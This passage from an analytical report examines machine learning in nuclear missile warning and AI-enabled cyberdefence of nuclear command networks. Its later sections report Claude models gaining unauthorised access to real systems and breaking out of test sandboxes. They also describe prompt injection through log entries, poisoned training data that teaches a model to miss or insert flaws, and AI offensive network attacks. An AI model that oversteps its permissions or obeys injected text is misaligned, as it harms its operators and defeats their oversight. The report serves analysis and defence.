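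Nobody has confirmed that the clouds were there, but the Soviet response fits the theory. The next year, the Soviet Union apparently began using a satellite in a different orbit as a backup, so that it could always see the missile fields from two very different angles. A cloud that reflects sunlight into one satellite's sensor should not also reflect it into the other's. Programmers also changed the software to filter out reflections.

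### Why one alarm means so little

Ambiguous signals were common in the 18 months to June 1980. According to Hart and Goldwater, American officers held 3,703 routine conferences about sensor readings or changes to the sensors, and another 147 about possible threats to North America. Only four events (five by GAO's count) reached the next level, which brings in senior commanders, and none reached the level that includes the president.

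Because real attacks are so rare, almost all the alarms from even a very good sensor will be false. For example, suppose the chance of an attack on any given day is one in a million. A sensor detects 99% of attacks, and on a day without an attack it has a one-in-10,000 chance of raising a false alarm. These numbers are only illustrative, since nobody knows the true chance of an attack and real sensors' error rates are secret.

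Bayes' rule gives the chance that an alarm is real. If *p* is the chance of an attack, *d* the chance that the sensor detects it and *f* the chance of a false alarm, then:

chance of attack, given an alarm = *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

The result is about 1%. Counting days makes it easier to see why. About 100 attacks would occur in 100 million days, and the table shows how many alarms in that period would be real and how many would be false.

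| Evidence | Real alarms | False alarms | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 99 | 10,000 | About 1% |
| Two independent sensors agree | 98 | 1 | About 99% |
| Two sensors agree, but a shared fault misleads both on one day in 100,000 | 98 | About 1,000 | About 9% |

Two mediocre sensors are therefore far better than one, but only if their errors are independent. A shared fault that occurs about once in 270 years is enough to lower the figure from 99% to 9%. Making each sensor ten times less prone to false alarms would leave the figure at about 9% if the shared fault remained as common. Making the shared fault ten times rarer would raise it to about 49%, even with the original sensors.

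Requiring agreement makes the system miss more attacks, because both sensors must detect an attack before the system reports it. In this example, it would miss about two attacks in 100 instead of one.

The chance that an alarm signals a real attack also depends heavily on how likely an attack seemed beforehand. If a crisis raised the daily chance of attack to one in a thousand, one alarm from one sensor would imply about a 91% chance of attack. That figure would be correct if the crisis really were that dangerous. But if a forged video or an earlier false report had made leaders overestimate the danger, they would also overestimate the chance that the alarm was real.

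### What makes two sensors independent

Dual phenomenology, the two-sensor rule, applies this reasoning, because most natural causes of error affect either the infrared satellites or the radars but not both. On 3 October 1979, for example, a radar in Oregon reported a missile launched from a submarine. Colonel William Odom, Brzezinski's military assistant, got the news by phone at four in the morning and wondered how to use the "remaining four or five minutes", according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022). The radar had picked up an old rocket body that was about to fall out of orbit and had no burning motor for a satellite to detect.

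The second sensor also has to cover the place where the suspected launch happened. In January 1995 a scientific rocket from Norway looked on Russian radar like an American Trident missile fired from a submarine. Forden and colleagues think Russian leaders were reassured because their satellites showed no launches from American missile fields. But those satellites could not reliably detect submarine launches from the Atlantic or Pacific. This may be why the Russians reportedly tracked the rocket for about ten minutes before ending the alert.

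Using sensors that rely on different physics is not enough by itself, because faults can also occur in the computers and communications downstream. This happened in 1979 and June 1980, while the sensors were working. Officers could tell because the satellites and the main submarine-warning radars sent data directly to all four major command posts as well as through NORAD. The radars that watched for land-based missiles reported only to NORAD, so a fault there could have affected the radar data that every command post received.

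Independence therefore has to extend from the sensor to the screen, through separate communications, computers and software. Machine learning models also need separate training data, because two models trained on the same examples may learn the same mistake.

### One model for both sensors

The Defense Innovation Unit is seeking software, called the "Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine", that would combine many of these streams. It would produce alerts with confidence scores for analysts or automated systems within five seconds of receiving the data, according to Military Times' *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (2026). Nothing public suggests that the Pentagon wants it to replace the two-sensor rule.

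Combining data in this way helps because a faint heat signal and a faint radar track might each be too weak to justify an alarm, but convincing together. Saltini and colleagues expect AI that combines sensor data to reduce false alarms and confirm real threats faster. If the sensors' errors were independent and the model weighted their readings correctly, its calculation would be the same as the arithmetic in the table.

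Any single program that interprets both sensor streams, including a machine learning model, can introduce errors into both readings. A model may also learn to use one sensor's data when interpreting the other's. Once a heat signal suggests a missile, for example, the model may count a weak radar echo as a detection when it would otherwise have treated it as noise. The operator is then told that two sensors agree, although the second reading partly depends on the first. A single score also hides disagreements between sensors. Such disagreements helped officers recognise the false alarms of 1979 and 1980.

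A safer design would keep two complete warning chains, one for infrared and one for radar, each with its own computers and, if it uses machine learning, its own model. Only these two chains would count towards the two-sensor rule. A model combining data from both sensors could run beside them and flag something analysts had missed, but a matching result from it would not count as further confirmation.

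This design costs more and is somewhat less sensitive. The loss of sensitivity should be small in a mass attack, which would produce strong signals on both kinds of sensor. It would matter more in an attack with a few hard-to-detect missiles, and a government that mainly feared such an attack might reasonably want to give the combined model more influence.

### What machine learning could add

Machine learning looks most useful for distinguishing between similar objects. Agahi reports that in 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing software for the US Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to assess whether it is a missile. She describes fewer false tracks as a hope rather than a measured result. Similar models could compare a heat signal with those of known missiles, or distinguish warheads from decoys.

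Conventional software can do some of this work too. NORAD kept a catalogue of more than 4,000 objects in orbit when the falling rocket body caused its alarm. GAO found that NORAD's computers were too weak to apply the most accurate tracking methods to most of those objects. Faster computers running ordinary orbital calculations might have identified the rocket body.

The case for machine learning is stronger for missiles that manoeuvre. Once a ballistic missile's engine stops, gravity largely determines its path, so a short radar track is enough to estimate where it will land. A missile that can turn has many possible destinations. Even an ordinary launch can be ambiguous at first. In March 1980, the Soviet Union fired four submarine missiles from near the Kuril Islands in a training exercise, and the possible impact points for one of them appeared to include the United States. A model trained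 on earlier flights could narrow down the likely targets, although an enemy might fly its missiles differently in wartime.

Models could also monitor sensors for failures by learning the normal pattern of each sensor's readings and flagging changes. Agahi considers this especially useful because technical failures have caused several false alarms. But it would have done little in June 1980, when the sensors were working and the fault was in the messages. Comparing each outgoing message with the data behind it was a simpler and more reliable fix.

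### Learning about attacks that have never happened

There are no nuclear missile attacks to learn from, but engineers can train a model on data from missile tests, space launches and conventional wars. American warning satellites reportedly detected every Scud missile Iraq fired during the 1991 Gulf War. But these launches differ from a nuclear attack, which might involve hundreds of missiles, jamming, damaged sensors and nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere.

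The lack of attacks also makes ordinary accuracy scores worthless, because a program that always reported "no attack" would have been right every day since warning systems began operating.

Simulations can supply the missing training data, but a simulated attack reflects its designers' beliefs about what the enemy would do. In the 1979 false alarm, the data on NORAD's screens came from a simulated Soviet mass attack. A model trained on similar simulations might have assigned an extremely high probability to a real attack, because the data would have closely matched its training data.

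Petrov also relied on an assumption of this kind when he correctly judged that night's alarm to be false. He expected a real attack to be massive. But an enemy might first launch a few missiles to blind radars, which is one reason the single Norwegian rocket looked threatening in 1995. A model built on Petrov's assumption could miss such an attack.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Several remedies exist for these weaknesses, but little public evidence shows how well any of them works on missile-warning data, most of which is secret. Researchers know about them mainly from civilian tasks such as labelling photographs, where examples are plentiful and mistakes do little harm. The public record on missile warning from 2025 and 2026 consists mostly of plans and expert judgement.

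The September 2026 solicitation shows some of the problems the Pentagon still wants to solve. The Defense Innovation Unit wrote that existing tools struggle to separate objects that are close together, track emerging threats and keep their models of those threats up to date. According to ExecutiveGov's *DOW Seeks AI Tools to Track Space & Missile Threats* (2026), the new software must give high-confidence alerts about closely spaced objects even when the data are degraded. This is difficult because poor data should usually make a system less confident.

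ExecutiveGov also reports that companies will demonstrate their products in an unclassified test environment. Good results there would show that the software works, but would provide little evidence of how often it would raise false alarms with real warning sensors. Both news reports give a numerical target for speed but mention none for false alarms.

### Checks based on physics

A simple program can check whether a learned model's conclusion is physically possible. The program needs no examples of attacks, and people can inspect every rule in it.

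Some rules concern the order of detections. In a real attack, satellites should detect the launches first, coastal radars should pick up submarine-launched missiles within minutes, and the northern radars should detect land-based missiles several minutes after that. If the model reports an attack but the radars don't detect missiles when expected, the program can mark the warning as doubtful. Other rules concern heat and light. Hot water vapour and carbon dioxide in a missile's exhaust radiate strongly at infrared wavelengths of 2.7 and 4.3 micrometres, so a heat source with a different spectrum is unlikely to be a rocket. A program can also calculate when the sun, a satellite and a missile field will line up as they did in 1983.

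The program should label a signal that sunlight may have caused, but leave it on the screen. An enemy can calculate when sunlight could cause false signals as easily as the defender can, and could attack at those times if the software deleted every signal that arrived then. A second satellite at another angle is a better solution because it can check the signal.

Tests based on physics can rule out impossible attacks but not harmless events that look like attacks. The Norwegian rocket would have passed many such tests. Its first two stages fell away below the radar's view. Its burnt-out third stage trailed behind at about the distance of a Trident's discarded first stage, and the rocket shed its nosecone at about the same height and speed as a Trident. Forden and colleagues conclude that the Russian computers were almost certainly programmed to raise an alarm when they detected exactly this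 pattern.

### Separately built models

If both warning chains use machine learning, separate teams can build the two models with different training data and simulators. This lowers the chance that both models will share a mistake. NORAD applied the same principle after the alarm of 6 June 1980 by switching to a backup computer with different hardware and software.

Teams that work separately can still make the same errors. Software engineers have found since the 1980s that independently written programs tend to fail on the same difficult cases more often than chance would predict, and models can share errors for similar reasons. For example, two missile-warning teams might use the same intelligence estimate of how a new Russian missile behaves, and both would be wrong if the estimate was wrong.

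Testers can measure how often the two models fail together by giving them matching infrared and radar data from the same simulated events. If each model failed on 1% of events and their errors were independent, both would fail on about 0.01%. A joint failure rate of 0.5% would be 50 times higher, so the models' agreement would be much weaker evidence than if their errors were independent. The test can't reveal mistakes that the simulator shares with both models, and finding the very rare joint failures that matter most would take an enormous number of trials.

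### Confidence scores that mean what they say

A model is calibrated if its probabilities match what happens, so that about 70% of the alerts it rates as 70% likely to be real turn out to be real. Engineers normally check this by comparing the model's past probabilities with outcomes, and adjust the probabilities if the model is too confident. In civilian tests, neural networks have often been overconfident, and adjustments that worked on one set of images have worked less well when the images changed.

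For nuclear attack, there are no outcomes to compare with a model's scores. The training data are also a problem, because engineers usually include attacks far more often than they occur in reality. In the worked example, the single sensor's alarm is 9,900 times more likely on a day with an attack than on a day without one. A model that learned perfectly from data in which half the days contained attacks would give that alarm a score of 99.99%. At the example's true rate of one attack in a million days, the same alarm has only about a 1% chance of being genuine.

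Engineers can correct the score if they know the true rate of attacks, but nobody knows that rate in a crisis. It may be better for the model to report only the strength of the evidence, here the factor of 9,900, and let people judge how likely war is. They would need training to use that number, and a display that didn't make an attack look more certain than the evidence justified.

### Inputs unlike the training data

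A model can assign high confidence to its classification of data unlike anything in its training set. To guard against this, engineers add a detector that measures how far new data lie from the training examples. When the distance is too great, the system passes the data to a person instead of classifying them.

Such a detector could be useful when a sensor is damaged or a new type of rocket produces an odd signal, but it misses false data that look normal. Two of the historical alarms illustrate this limit. The Norwegian rocket was a new configuration for that launch site, but on radar it closely resembled a Trident, so there might have been nothing unusual to detect. The simulated attack of 1979 would also have resembled the training data of a model trained on simulations.

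A detector that flags unfamiliar data could also cause the system to miss a real nuclear attack. Such an attack would be unlike anything the sensors had recorded, so the detector might flag it as unfamiliar. If the software then discarded the data, it would hide the attack. Officers should therefore check any unfamiliar signal against the raw sensor data and the other warning chain, and should never treat it as evidence that nothing is happening.

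### Deliberate deception

The remedies so far mostly assume that errors happen by accident. An enemy could cause them on purpose by changing what the sensor detects or by altering the data it has collected.

The check that NORAD added in 1980 finds accidental damage, but an intruder who changes a message can also recalculate the number attached to it. A digital signature gives much stronger protection because only someone with the sensor's secret key can produce a valid one. A valid signature proves that the data came from the sensor and that nobody has changed them since. It does not protect against a decoy that gives off heat like a missile's, or against an intruder who corrupted the model's training data beforehand.

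The usual defence against adversarial inputs is adversarial training, in which engineers create such inputs and teach the model to classify them correctly. This helps against attacks similar to the ones in training, but often makes the model less accurate on ordinary data. In civilian research, attackers who knew how a defence worked have repeatedly found ways around it. Keeping a military model secret gives it some protection, but its designers can't know which attacks an enemy has prepared for a war.

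A second kind of sensor helps here too, although a strict rule that both must agree protects better against a faked attack than against a hidden one. To fake an attack, an enemy would have to produce false rocket plumes and false radar tracks that matched in time, position and speed. An enemy trying to hide an attack might need to fool only one of the two sensor chains, because a warning requires both.

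An enemy might also cause false alarms that it wants officers to dismiss. A series of them could teach officers to distrust the system, or persuade them to switch off a model that was working. Hart and Goldwater asked whether officers who had handled stray data so well in 1980 could have recognised a real attack that followed it. Shanahan warns that manipulated data could also spread from one AI system to others that use its output. Keeping the raw data and a record of each model's output would help officers find where the deception began, if they had time to look.

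## Can AI-enabled cyberdefence protect nuclear command networks?

An intruder has to get into the network that carries sensor data or launch orders before altering the data or delaying an order. AI can help defenders find and repair the flaws that would let an intruder in, spot suspicious traffic and disconnect compromised machines. AI tools have found thousands of flaws in ordinary software. In nuclear command, however, a bad repair or a hasty disconnection could do as much damage as an intruder.

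Very little is public about how nuclear forces use AI for cyberdefence. Scharre and Depp told War on the Rocks that the Pentagon was bringing AI into NC3 cybersecurity, but there seems to be no public account of which networks it protects, what it is allowed to do there or how well it performs. Most of the evidence comes from civilian software.

### How an intruder could get in

Digital equipment carries more information than the hardware it replaces and is easier to maintain. It also contains far more code, much of it from outside companies, and has more connections. *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons* (Lindsay, 2019) lists possible ways into every part of a nuclear force, from the laboratories to the warheads.

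Attackers can reach a military network through its suppliers, whose own networks may be easier to enter. In 2020, the American company SolarWinds discovered that it had been sending customers a software update containing a backdoor planted by Russian intelligence. The update carried SolarWinds' genuine digital signature, because the intruders had altered the program before the company signed it.

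Maintenance equipment is another route for malicious software, because technicians connect laptops and test sets to machines that have no other link to the outside. In 2008, a memory stick carried malicious software onto American military networks, including classified ones that were separate from the internet.

Satellites carry both warnings and orders, and their ground stations and terminals contain ordinary computers. As Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, attackers broke into the management network of a commercial satellite service run by Viasat and disabled tens of thousands of modems without needing to compromise the satellite itself.

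The conventional forces that share most American NC3 systems add many more users and connections, and each is another possible way in.

Isolating a network from the internet stops strangers from probing it remotely. If an intruder does get code inside, the code can't easily send back what it finds or receive new instructions. Isolation does not stop an insider, an infected laptop or a chip that someone altered in the factory. The Stuxnet program, which sabotaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, reached its target without an internet connection. Lindsay takes Stuxnet as proof that the United States and Israel were willing to disrupt nuclear infrastructure, but also as evidence that covert sabotage is hard. Attacking an isolated network therefore requires an expensive intelligence operation, which deters most attackers but perhaps not a rival nuclear state.

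Isolation also makes defenders' work harder. Updates arrive late and by hand, and a commercial AI model that runs in its developer's data centre can't monitor an isolated network, so the armed forces need a copy that runs on their own computers.

### A contest for automatic repair

A vulnerability is a flaw that lets an attacker make a program do something its owner didn't intend. Engineers have long searched for vulnerabilities by fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of random inputs and recording which ones crash it. A language model can also read the code and work out where a flaw is likely to be.

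DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, tested systems that combine these methods in its AI Cyber Challenge. The systems had to find and patch flaws in real open-source projects with no human help, according to *SoK* (2026), a review of the competition. For the final in August 2025, the organisers planted 63 flaws in software totalling 54 million lines of code.

DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the seven teams' systems found 54 of the planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%). A year earlier, semifinalists had found 37% and patched 25%. Teams submitted patches in 45 minutes on average and spent about $152 per task. Their systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted and supplied patches for 11. By March 2026, the teams had found 83 more in important software outside the competition, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

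The totals cover all seven systems, so a defender who bought only one should expect less. The cost also excludes paying people to review each patch before using it.

That review matters because a patch can pass such systems' own checks and still cause a failure that no test covers. The systems typically run the patched program on the input that exposed the flaw, then run the project's existing tests to see whether anything else has broken. Without a mathematical proof of correctness, somebody has to decide how much testing is enough, and a program that carries missile warnings needs a great deal of it.

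### What the models of 2026 found

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a language model so skilled at breaking into software that the company initially gave it only to selected partners. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) put the model and a program's source code on a computer cut off from the internet, and asked it to find a vulnerability. The model read the code, guessed where flaws might be and ran the program to check. A second copy then judged whether the reported flaw was real and important.

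The model found previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. The search that found it took about a thousand runs and cost less than $20,000 in total.

Some of the findings affect how engineers should build nuclear systems. One flaw was in a virtual machine monitor, the software that keeps programs separate when they share a computer. The model failed to turn it into a working attack, but the flaw is a good reason to run launch software on its own processor rather than rely on other software to protect it. Another flaw was in wolfSSL, an encryption library used in billions of devices, and would have let an attacker forge the certificates that prove a website's identity. It shows that strong encryption can't protect a message if the program that applies it is flawed.

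Repairs have gone much more slowly than discovery. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes the first weeks of the company's effort to secure important software with about 50 partners, who together found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Anthropic also used an AI model to scan over 1,000 open-source projects. Reviewers checked 1,752 findings the model had rated serious. About 91% were real, but only 62% were as serious as the model had estimated. By 22 May, the company had reported 530 serious flaws to the software's maintainers, who had patched 75. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down.

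Anthropic expected many more patches to follow, but the backlog was still there in November. Without duplicates and withdrawn findings, Anthropic's public register held 5,276 flaws, of which maintainers had fixed only about 4%. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports a lower figure from Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck, who counted 217 fixes against 37,966 candidate flaws, or about 0.6%. That comparison is too harsh, because Anthropic (2026) counts every crash or suspicion as a candidate before anyone has checked it. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program cURL, examined 34 of the reported flaws and concluded that 19 were not vulnerabilities.

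The models have kept improving. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, released in September, called it the company's strongest model yet for cybersecurity. Two months later, its successor Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 known flaws, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Tests on known flaws can overstate a model's ability if it memorized them from its training data. Mozilla's experience is more informative for defenders. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in a single version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview, and one of its engineers said each later round left fewer and subtler bugs to find.

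A nuclear programme is more like Mozilla than a volunteer project, because it owns its code and can pay people to fix it. Companies using another Anthropic model to repair their own software patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, although none of them had to get a nuclear safety certificate first.

### Why nuclear equipment is slow to repair

Every patch changes a certified program. For the most sensitive American weapon software, the outside team must then repeat its cross-check, so a patch that took 45 minutes to write may not be installed for a long time.

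The delay is dangerous when the nuclear system contains commercial software. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) points out that a published patch is a guide to the flaw it repairs. Civilian users can install the patch immediately, while the nuclear version stays exposed to anyone who has studied the patch. Keeping the flaws unpublished does not remove the risk, because an AI scanner produces a complete inventory of the unrepaired flaws in a country's nuclear command system, which would be one of the most valuable documents an enemy could steal.

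Engineers can reduce the delay by ranking flaws according to whether an intruder could reach them and certifying many repairs together. AI could also draft the tests and records that certifiers need, provided the certifiers check them independently.

Some old equipment can't be patched, perhaps because the manufacturer has closed or because nobody has the source code or a spare machine to test a repair on. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, suggests building AI defences around such systems, according to Townhall's *Former National Security Official Offers Interesting Reason for Wave of Outages* (2026). In nuclear command, a simpler device may provide much of this protection. Launch orders are short and have a fixed format, so a gateway program small enough for an engineer to read in full could block anything that doesn't match it. The program would still have to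 let every genuine order through, including one that arrives damaged over a poor radio link.

The best time to use AI scanners is before new equipment enters service, when repairs cost little and certifiers have to examine only the corrected version. The Pentagon's current modernisation is an opportunity to do this that it won't have again for decades.

### When the repair causes the outage

On 17 November 2026, the network that the US National Security Agency (NSA) uses to store and share classified information went offline. The NSA intercepts foreign communications and makes the codes that authenticate American nuclear orders. CBS News' *National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability* traced the failure to urgent fixes for flaws in PHP, a programming language that about 70% of websites use. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that some systems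 had not come back up as expected after patching.

CBS News reports that AI helped to find the flaws, but The Record considered AI's role unknown, according to The Vanguard USA's *DNI Clayton* (2026). The wider pressure to patch systems quickly is clearer. Mother Jones' *It feels like everything is breaking, and it's not even hackers* (2026) reports that Clayton told Congress the rate of patching was increasing, and that Senator Mark Warner said AI was forcing organisations to repair many systems at once, including some that couldn't handle such rapid change.

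The NSA said its critical work continued during the outage. According to Attack of the Fanboy's *NSA internal network used to share classified information faces an outage*, officials also said that communication with the president remained secure and that the agency had several backup networks for reaching him. No public report connects the outage with nuclear command.

The reaction in Washington is as relevant to nuclear risk as the failure itself. Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the Federal Aviation Administration had all suffered outages within days. Clayton called them separate maintenance problems, but Senator Chuck Schumer found the timing "too coincidental" and wanted a team of intelligence professionals to challenge that explanation. Nobody expected a nuclear attack that week. If a warning network failed during a confrontation with Russia or China, officials would have much more reason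 to suspect sabotage, and perhaps only minutes to learn that a technician's patch had caused the failure.

Engineers can make patching safer by first trying each patch on a separate copy of the system, as NORAD learned to do after 1979. They can also patch one of two redundant machines and leave the other alone until the first has run reliably. They should keep the old version ready to restore, and tell warning officers in advance which equipment might go down and when. In a crisis, commanders may reasonably postpone all patches except those for flaws that someone is already exploiting.

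### Spotting an intruder in the traffic

An anomaly detector learns what normal activity on a network looks like and flags departures from it, such as a maintenance laptop that connects at an unusual hour. It doesn't depend on a list of known attacks, so it may detect a new one. But because hostile events are rare, most of its alarms will be false, as with missile warnings.

Suppose a network records 1 million events a day, of which 10 are hostile. A detector that catches 99% of hostile events and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones will raise about 1,000 false alarms a day and about 10 true ones. If an analyst needs five minutes to check each alarm, checking a day's alarms will take about 84 hours, which is more than ten people can do in an eight-hour shift.

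| Detector | True alarms per day | False alarms per day | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 99% of hostile events, flags 0.1% of harmless ones | About 10 | About 1,000 | 1% |
| Catches 99%, flags 0.001% | About 10 | About 10 | 50% |
| Catches 50%, flags 0.001% | 5 | About 10 | 33% |

The detector in the last row may be the most realistic choice, since engineers usually have to give up some detection to reduce false alarms. Its lower detection rate may still be enough, because the ten hostile events may all belong to one intrusion, and a defender who catches any of them can start to investigate. If each event had an independent 50% chance of being missed, all ten would be missed in only about one in 1,000 intrusions.

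In practice, the chances would not be independent. An intruder who has stolen a technician's password and copies the technician's habits may look normal at every step. A patient intruder can also spread the work over months.

Nuclear networks should suit anomaly detection better than office networks because they have fewer users, and many of their messages have fixed formats and follow known routes. For the most predictable links, engineers can list the permitted connections and block or flag everything else. But during a crisis, commanders hold extra conferences, forces disperse and staff switch to backup equipment that they rarely use. A detector trained in peacetime would flag much of this activity as suspicious when analysts had the least time to check it.

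### Corrupting the defender's own model

If an intruder was already on the network when engineers recorded an anomaly detector's training data, the model will treat the intruder's activity as normal. If the model keeps learning in service, an intruder can also train it to accept suspicious activity by increasing that activity in steps too small to trigger an alarm. Engineers can prevent this by freezing the model, but it will then raise more false alarms as the network changes. A reasonable compromise is to retrain it occasionally, under supervision, and check that each new version still catches a fixed set of simulated intrusions that were not in the training data.

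Language models lengthen the supply chain because few armed forces will train a large one from scratch. Most will adapt a model that they download or obtain from a company. Someone who had poisoned the original training data could have taught the model to overlook a particular kind of flaw, or to introduce one when it writes a patch. As with launch software, checking the weights would not rule this out.

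It is safest to treat every AI-written patch as untrusted code. A person or a model from a different developer should review it, and conventional tools such as fuzzers, which have no training data to poison, should test it. Two language models may still miss the same flaws if they learned from the same public code. AI-written patches need stricter checks than AI scanners because a patch can introduce a new flaw. A scanner that misses a flaw leaves the defender no worse off, unless people trust it and stop looking themselves.

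### How much should the software do by itself?

An intruder can move through a network faster than an analyst can read an alarm, which is the main argument for letting software respond automatically. But a defending program needs extensive powers over machines to disconnect or repair them, and anyone who takes control of the program gains the same powers. A language model is especially vulnerable because an attacker may have written some of the text it reads, such as a log entry, and the model may treat that text as an instruction.

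The program may also exceed its permissions without an enemy's help. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests, after a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Newer models seem less likely to exceed their permissions, though they still sometimes do. Help Net Security reports that in weakened test environments where most tasks required breaking out, Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside its permitted area in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5.

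How much freedom to give the program should depend on what happens if the alarm is false.

| Automatic action | Harm if the alarm is false | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|
| Save extra records of the suspicious activity | Almost none | Software |
| Block one office computer for ten minutes | One person loses some time | Software, with an easy way to reverse it |
| Disconnect a warning sensor or a radio link to the forces | May hide an attack or block an order | A duty officer who has confirmed that a backup works |
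| Act against a computer outside the defender's network | May look like an attack on another country | Senior officials |

Attackers could exploit defence software that disconnects links automatically. An attacker who can't break a link directly might create enough suspicious traffic on it to make the software shut it down. By doing this on several links at once, the attacker could cut off a bomber base or a submarine transmitter without breaking into either.

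A separate program with fixed rules that the AI cannot change can limit this danger. It would carry out only certain requests from the AI, undo each action after a set time unless a person renewed it, and block any request that would close the last working route to any nuclear force. Some intruders would stay connected longer as a result. On a critical link, this is often a smaller risk than closing the link, because authentication codes still protect the orders, while a closed link stops them completely.

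### Rules for attacks on nuclear command

Actions outside the defender's network carry the greatest risk of escalation. In September 2026, Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University each proposed limits on such actions in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*. Both took part in a dialogue between American and Chinese experts that helps inform official talks.

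The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* reports that Sisson wants only humans to have the authority to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's NC3 or strategically important infrastructure. An autonomous system could malfunction or exceed its instructions, and the victim might not be able to tell whether the attack was accidental or ordered. Jiang would ban AI from autonomously attacking nuclear command systems or deciding by itself to use nuclear weapons. He also wants protection for energy, finance and healthcare, a shared definition of "meaningful human control", and a military hotline for AI incidents.

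Jiang describes a defensive system that responds automatically to suspicious activity. The other side mistakes the response for an attack and retaliates before anyone understands what happened. Sisson's rule would require a person to approve any counterattack that reached nuclear command. This would remove the quickest route to disaster with little military disadvantage, because there is rarely a good reason to attack a rival's nuclear command within seconds.

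The proposals would be hard to apply. Neither country could check the other's software, and neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals. China defines "NC3" more narrowly than the United States does, so a rule protecting it might leave out the early-warning satellites that Americans would most want it to cover. Most American NC3 systems also serve conventional forces, so a strict rule would require China to spare some targets that it would want to attack in a conventional war.

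The proposals concern attacks, but spying requires much the same access as sabotage, so a country that finds foreign software in its nuclear network can't be sure which it is for. Even if a person approved the intrusion, as the rule requires, the victim may see it as preparation for a first strike. Lindsay describes a past plan for such sabotage, Canopy Wing, a Cold War American programme to disrupt the Soviet Union's control of its forces, which alarmed Warsaw Pact officials when their spies found out about it. Banning all intrusions into nuclear command, including for spying, would address this problem more directly, but a ban would be even harder to verify, and intelligence agencies would resist it.

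### Does AI favour attackers or defenders?

Carlini and colleagues expect powerful language models to help defenders more than attackers in the long run. They compare the models with fuzzers, which also raised fears of helping attackers when they were new and are now an essential tool for defence. Defenders can scan their code before releasing it, so they can look for flaws before attackers do. A program also contains a limited number of flaws, so a defender who removes them faster than programmers add new ones should eventually leave attackers with little to exploit. Mozilla's experience is consistent with this argument.

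Attackers have an advantage because they may need only one usable flaw, while defenders have to repair them all. The skills that make a model good at patching also make it good at attacking, and defenders have repaired only a small share of the flaws found so far, leaving many to exploit. Carlini and colleagues accept that attackers could benefit more in the short term if developers release models carelessly.

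Tests by the UK AI Security Institute show that AI's offensive cyber skills have grown quickly. In April 2026, Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in 3 of 10 attempts, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*. The attack would take human experts about 20 hours. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that a newer version succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts a month later. The simulated network in the April test had no defenders or security monitoring, so these results are weak evidence of what the models could do against a well-guarded network.

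For most civilian software, the balance between attackers and defenders depends on how fast people install patches, and at present attackers probably benefit wherever that takes months. Operators patch the core of a nuclear command system more slowly than almost any other software, which helps attackers. But attackers usually lack the code, a connection to the network and real equipment to practise on. Lindsay writes that the difficulty of getting remote access and covert control "cannot be overstated". AI makes flaws much easier to find, but it helps less with physical access, such as getting a memory stick into a guarded building.

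An attacker who obtains a copy of the software overcomes much of that handicap, because models can also find flaws in compiled programs without the source code. AI is therefore most likely to help attackers first at the suppliers that hold such copies and in the conventional networks that connect to nuclear ones. Defenders should concentrate their scanning there, even though these systems look less important than the launch controls.

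Better defence doesn't remove every danger, because both sides keep their successes secret. Lindsay warns that hidden intrusions can lead states to misjudge each other's strength in a crisis. For example, a country that has secretly broken into its rival's command system may take greater risks because it believes it can block retaliation. If a routine patch has since closed that access, the rival is safer from sabotage, but the intruder may not know it has lost access and may still take those risks.

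### Keeping command working after a breach

No defender can be sure of keeping every intruder out, so the command system has to keep working even after an intruder gets in. The most useful measures for this are older than AI and work whether or not anyone has detected the intrusion.

Segmentation divides a network into parts with strict limits on what can pass between them. An intruder who enters through a maintenance office should then be unable to reach the computers that process warnings. The strongest barriers are physical, such as one-way links. Administrators often weaken segmentation over time by adding exceptions for convenience, and AI tools could help find these. The AI shouldn't control all the barriers, because an intruder who took it over could then open every one.

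Backup links help most when they differ from the main link. Two cables that run through the same make of router may fail together, whereas a cable and a long-range radio with different equipment probably won't. Lindsay recommends this kind of variety because many identical systems are easier to target than varied ones. He also notes that different systems are harder to connect and give staff more information to compare. Installing the same AI security product on every link would undo some of the benefit, since a bad update could disable all the links at once. At least one route for orders should therefore work without that product.

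Recovery depends on a copy of the software that the intruder could not have changed. Engineers store it offline, on media that can't be rewritten, and compare it bit by bit with the version that certifiers approved. They also need replacement hardware, because malicious code can survive in a device's firmware after they reinstall everything else. If the intruder came in through a supplier before certification, as in the SolarWinds case, the trusted copy may contain the malicious code too. Engineers who keep several older versions may be able to return to one that predates the intrusion, although that would also bring back flaws that later patches fixed.

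Crews need to practise the whole restoration process on real equipment, since a restored system may fail to start for the same reasons as a patched one. Even with practice, restoration may take hours. A president facing a missile warning has only minutes, so a second system with different software has to be running already.

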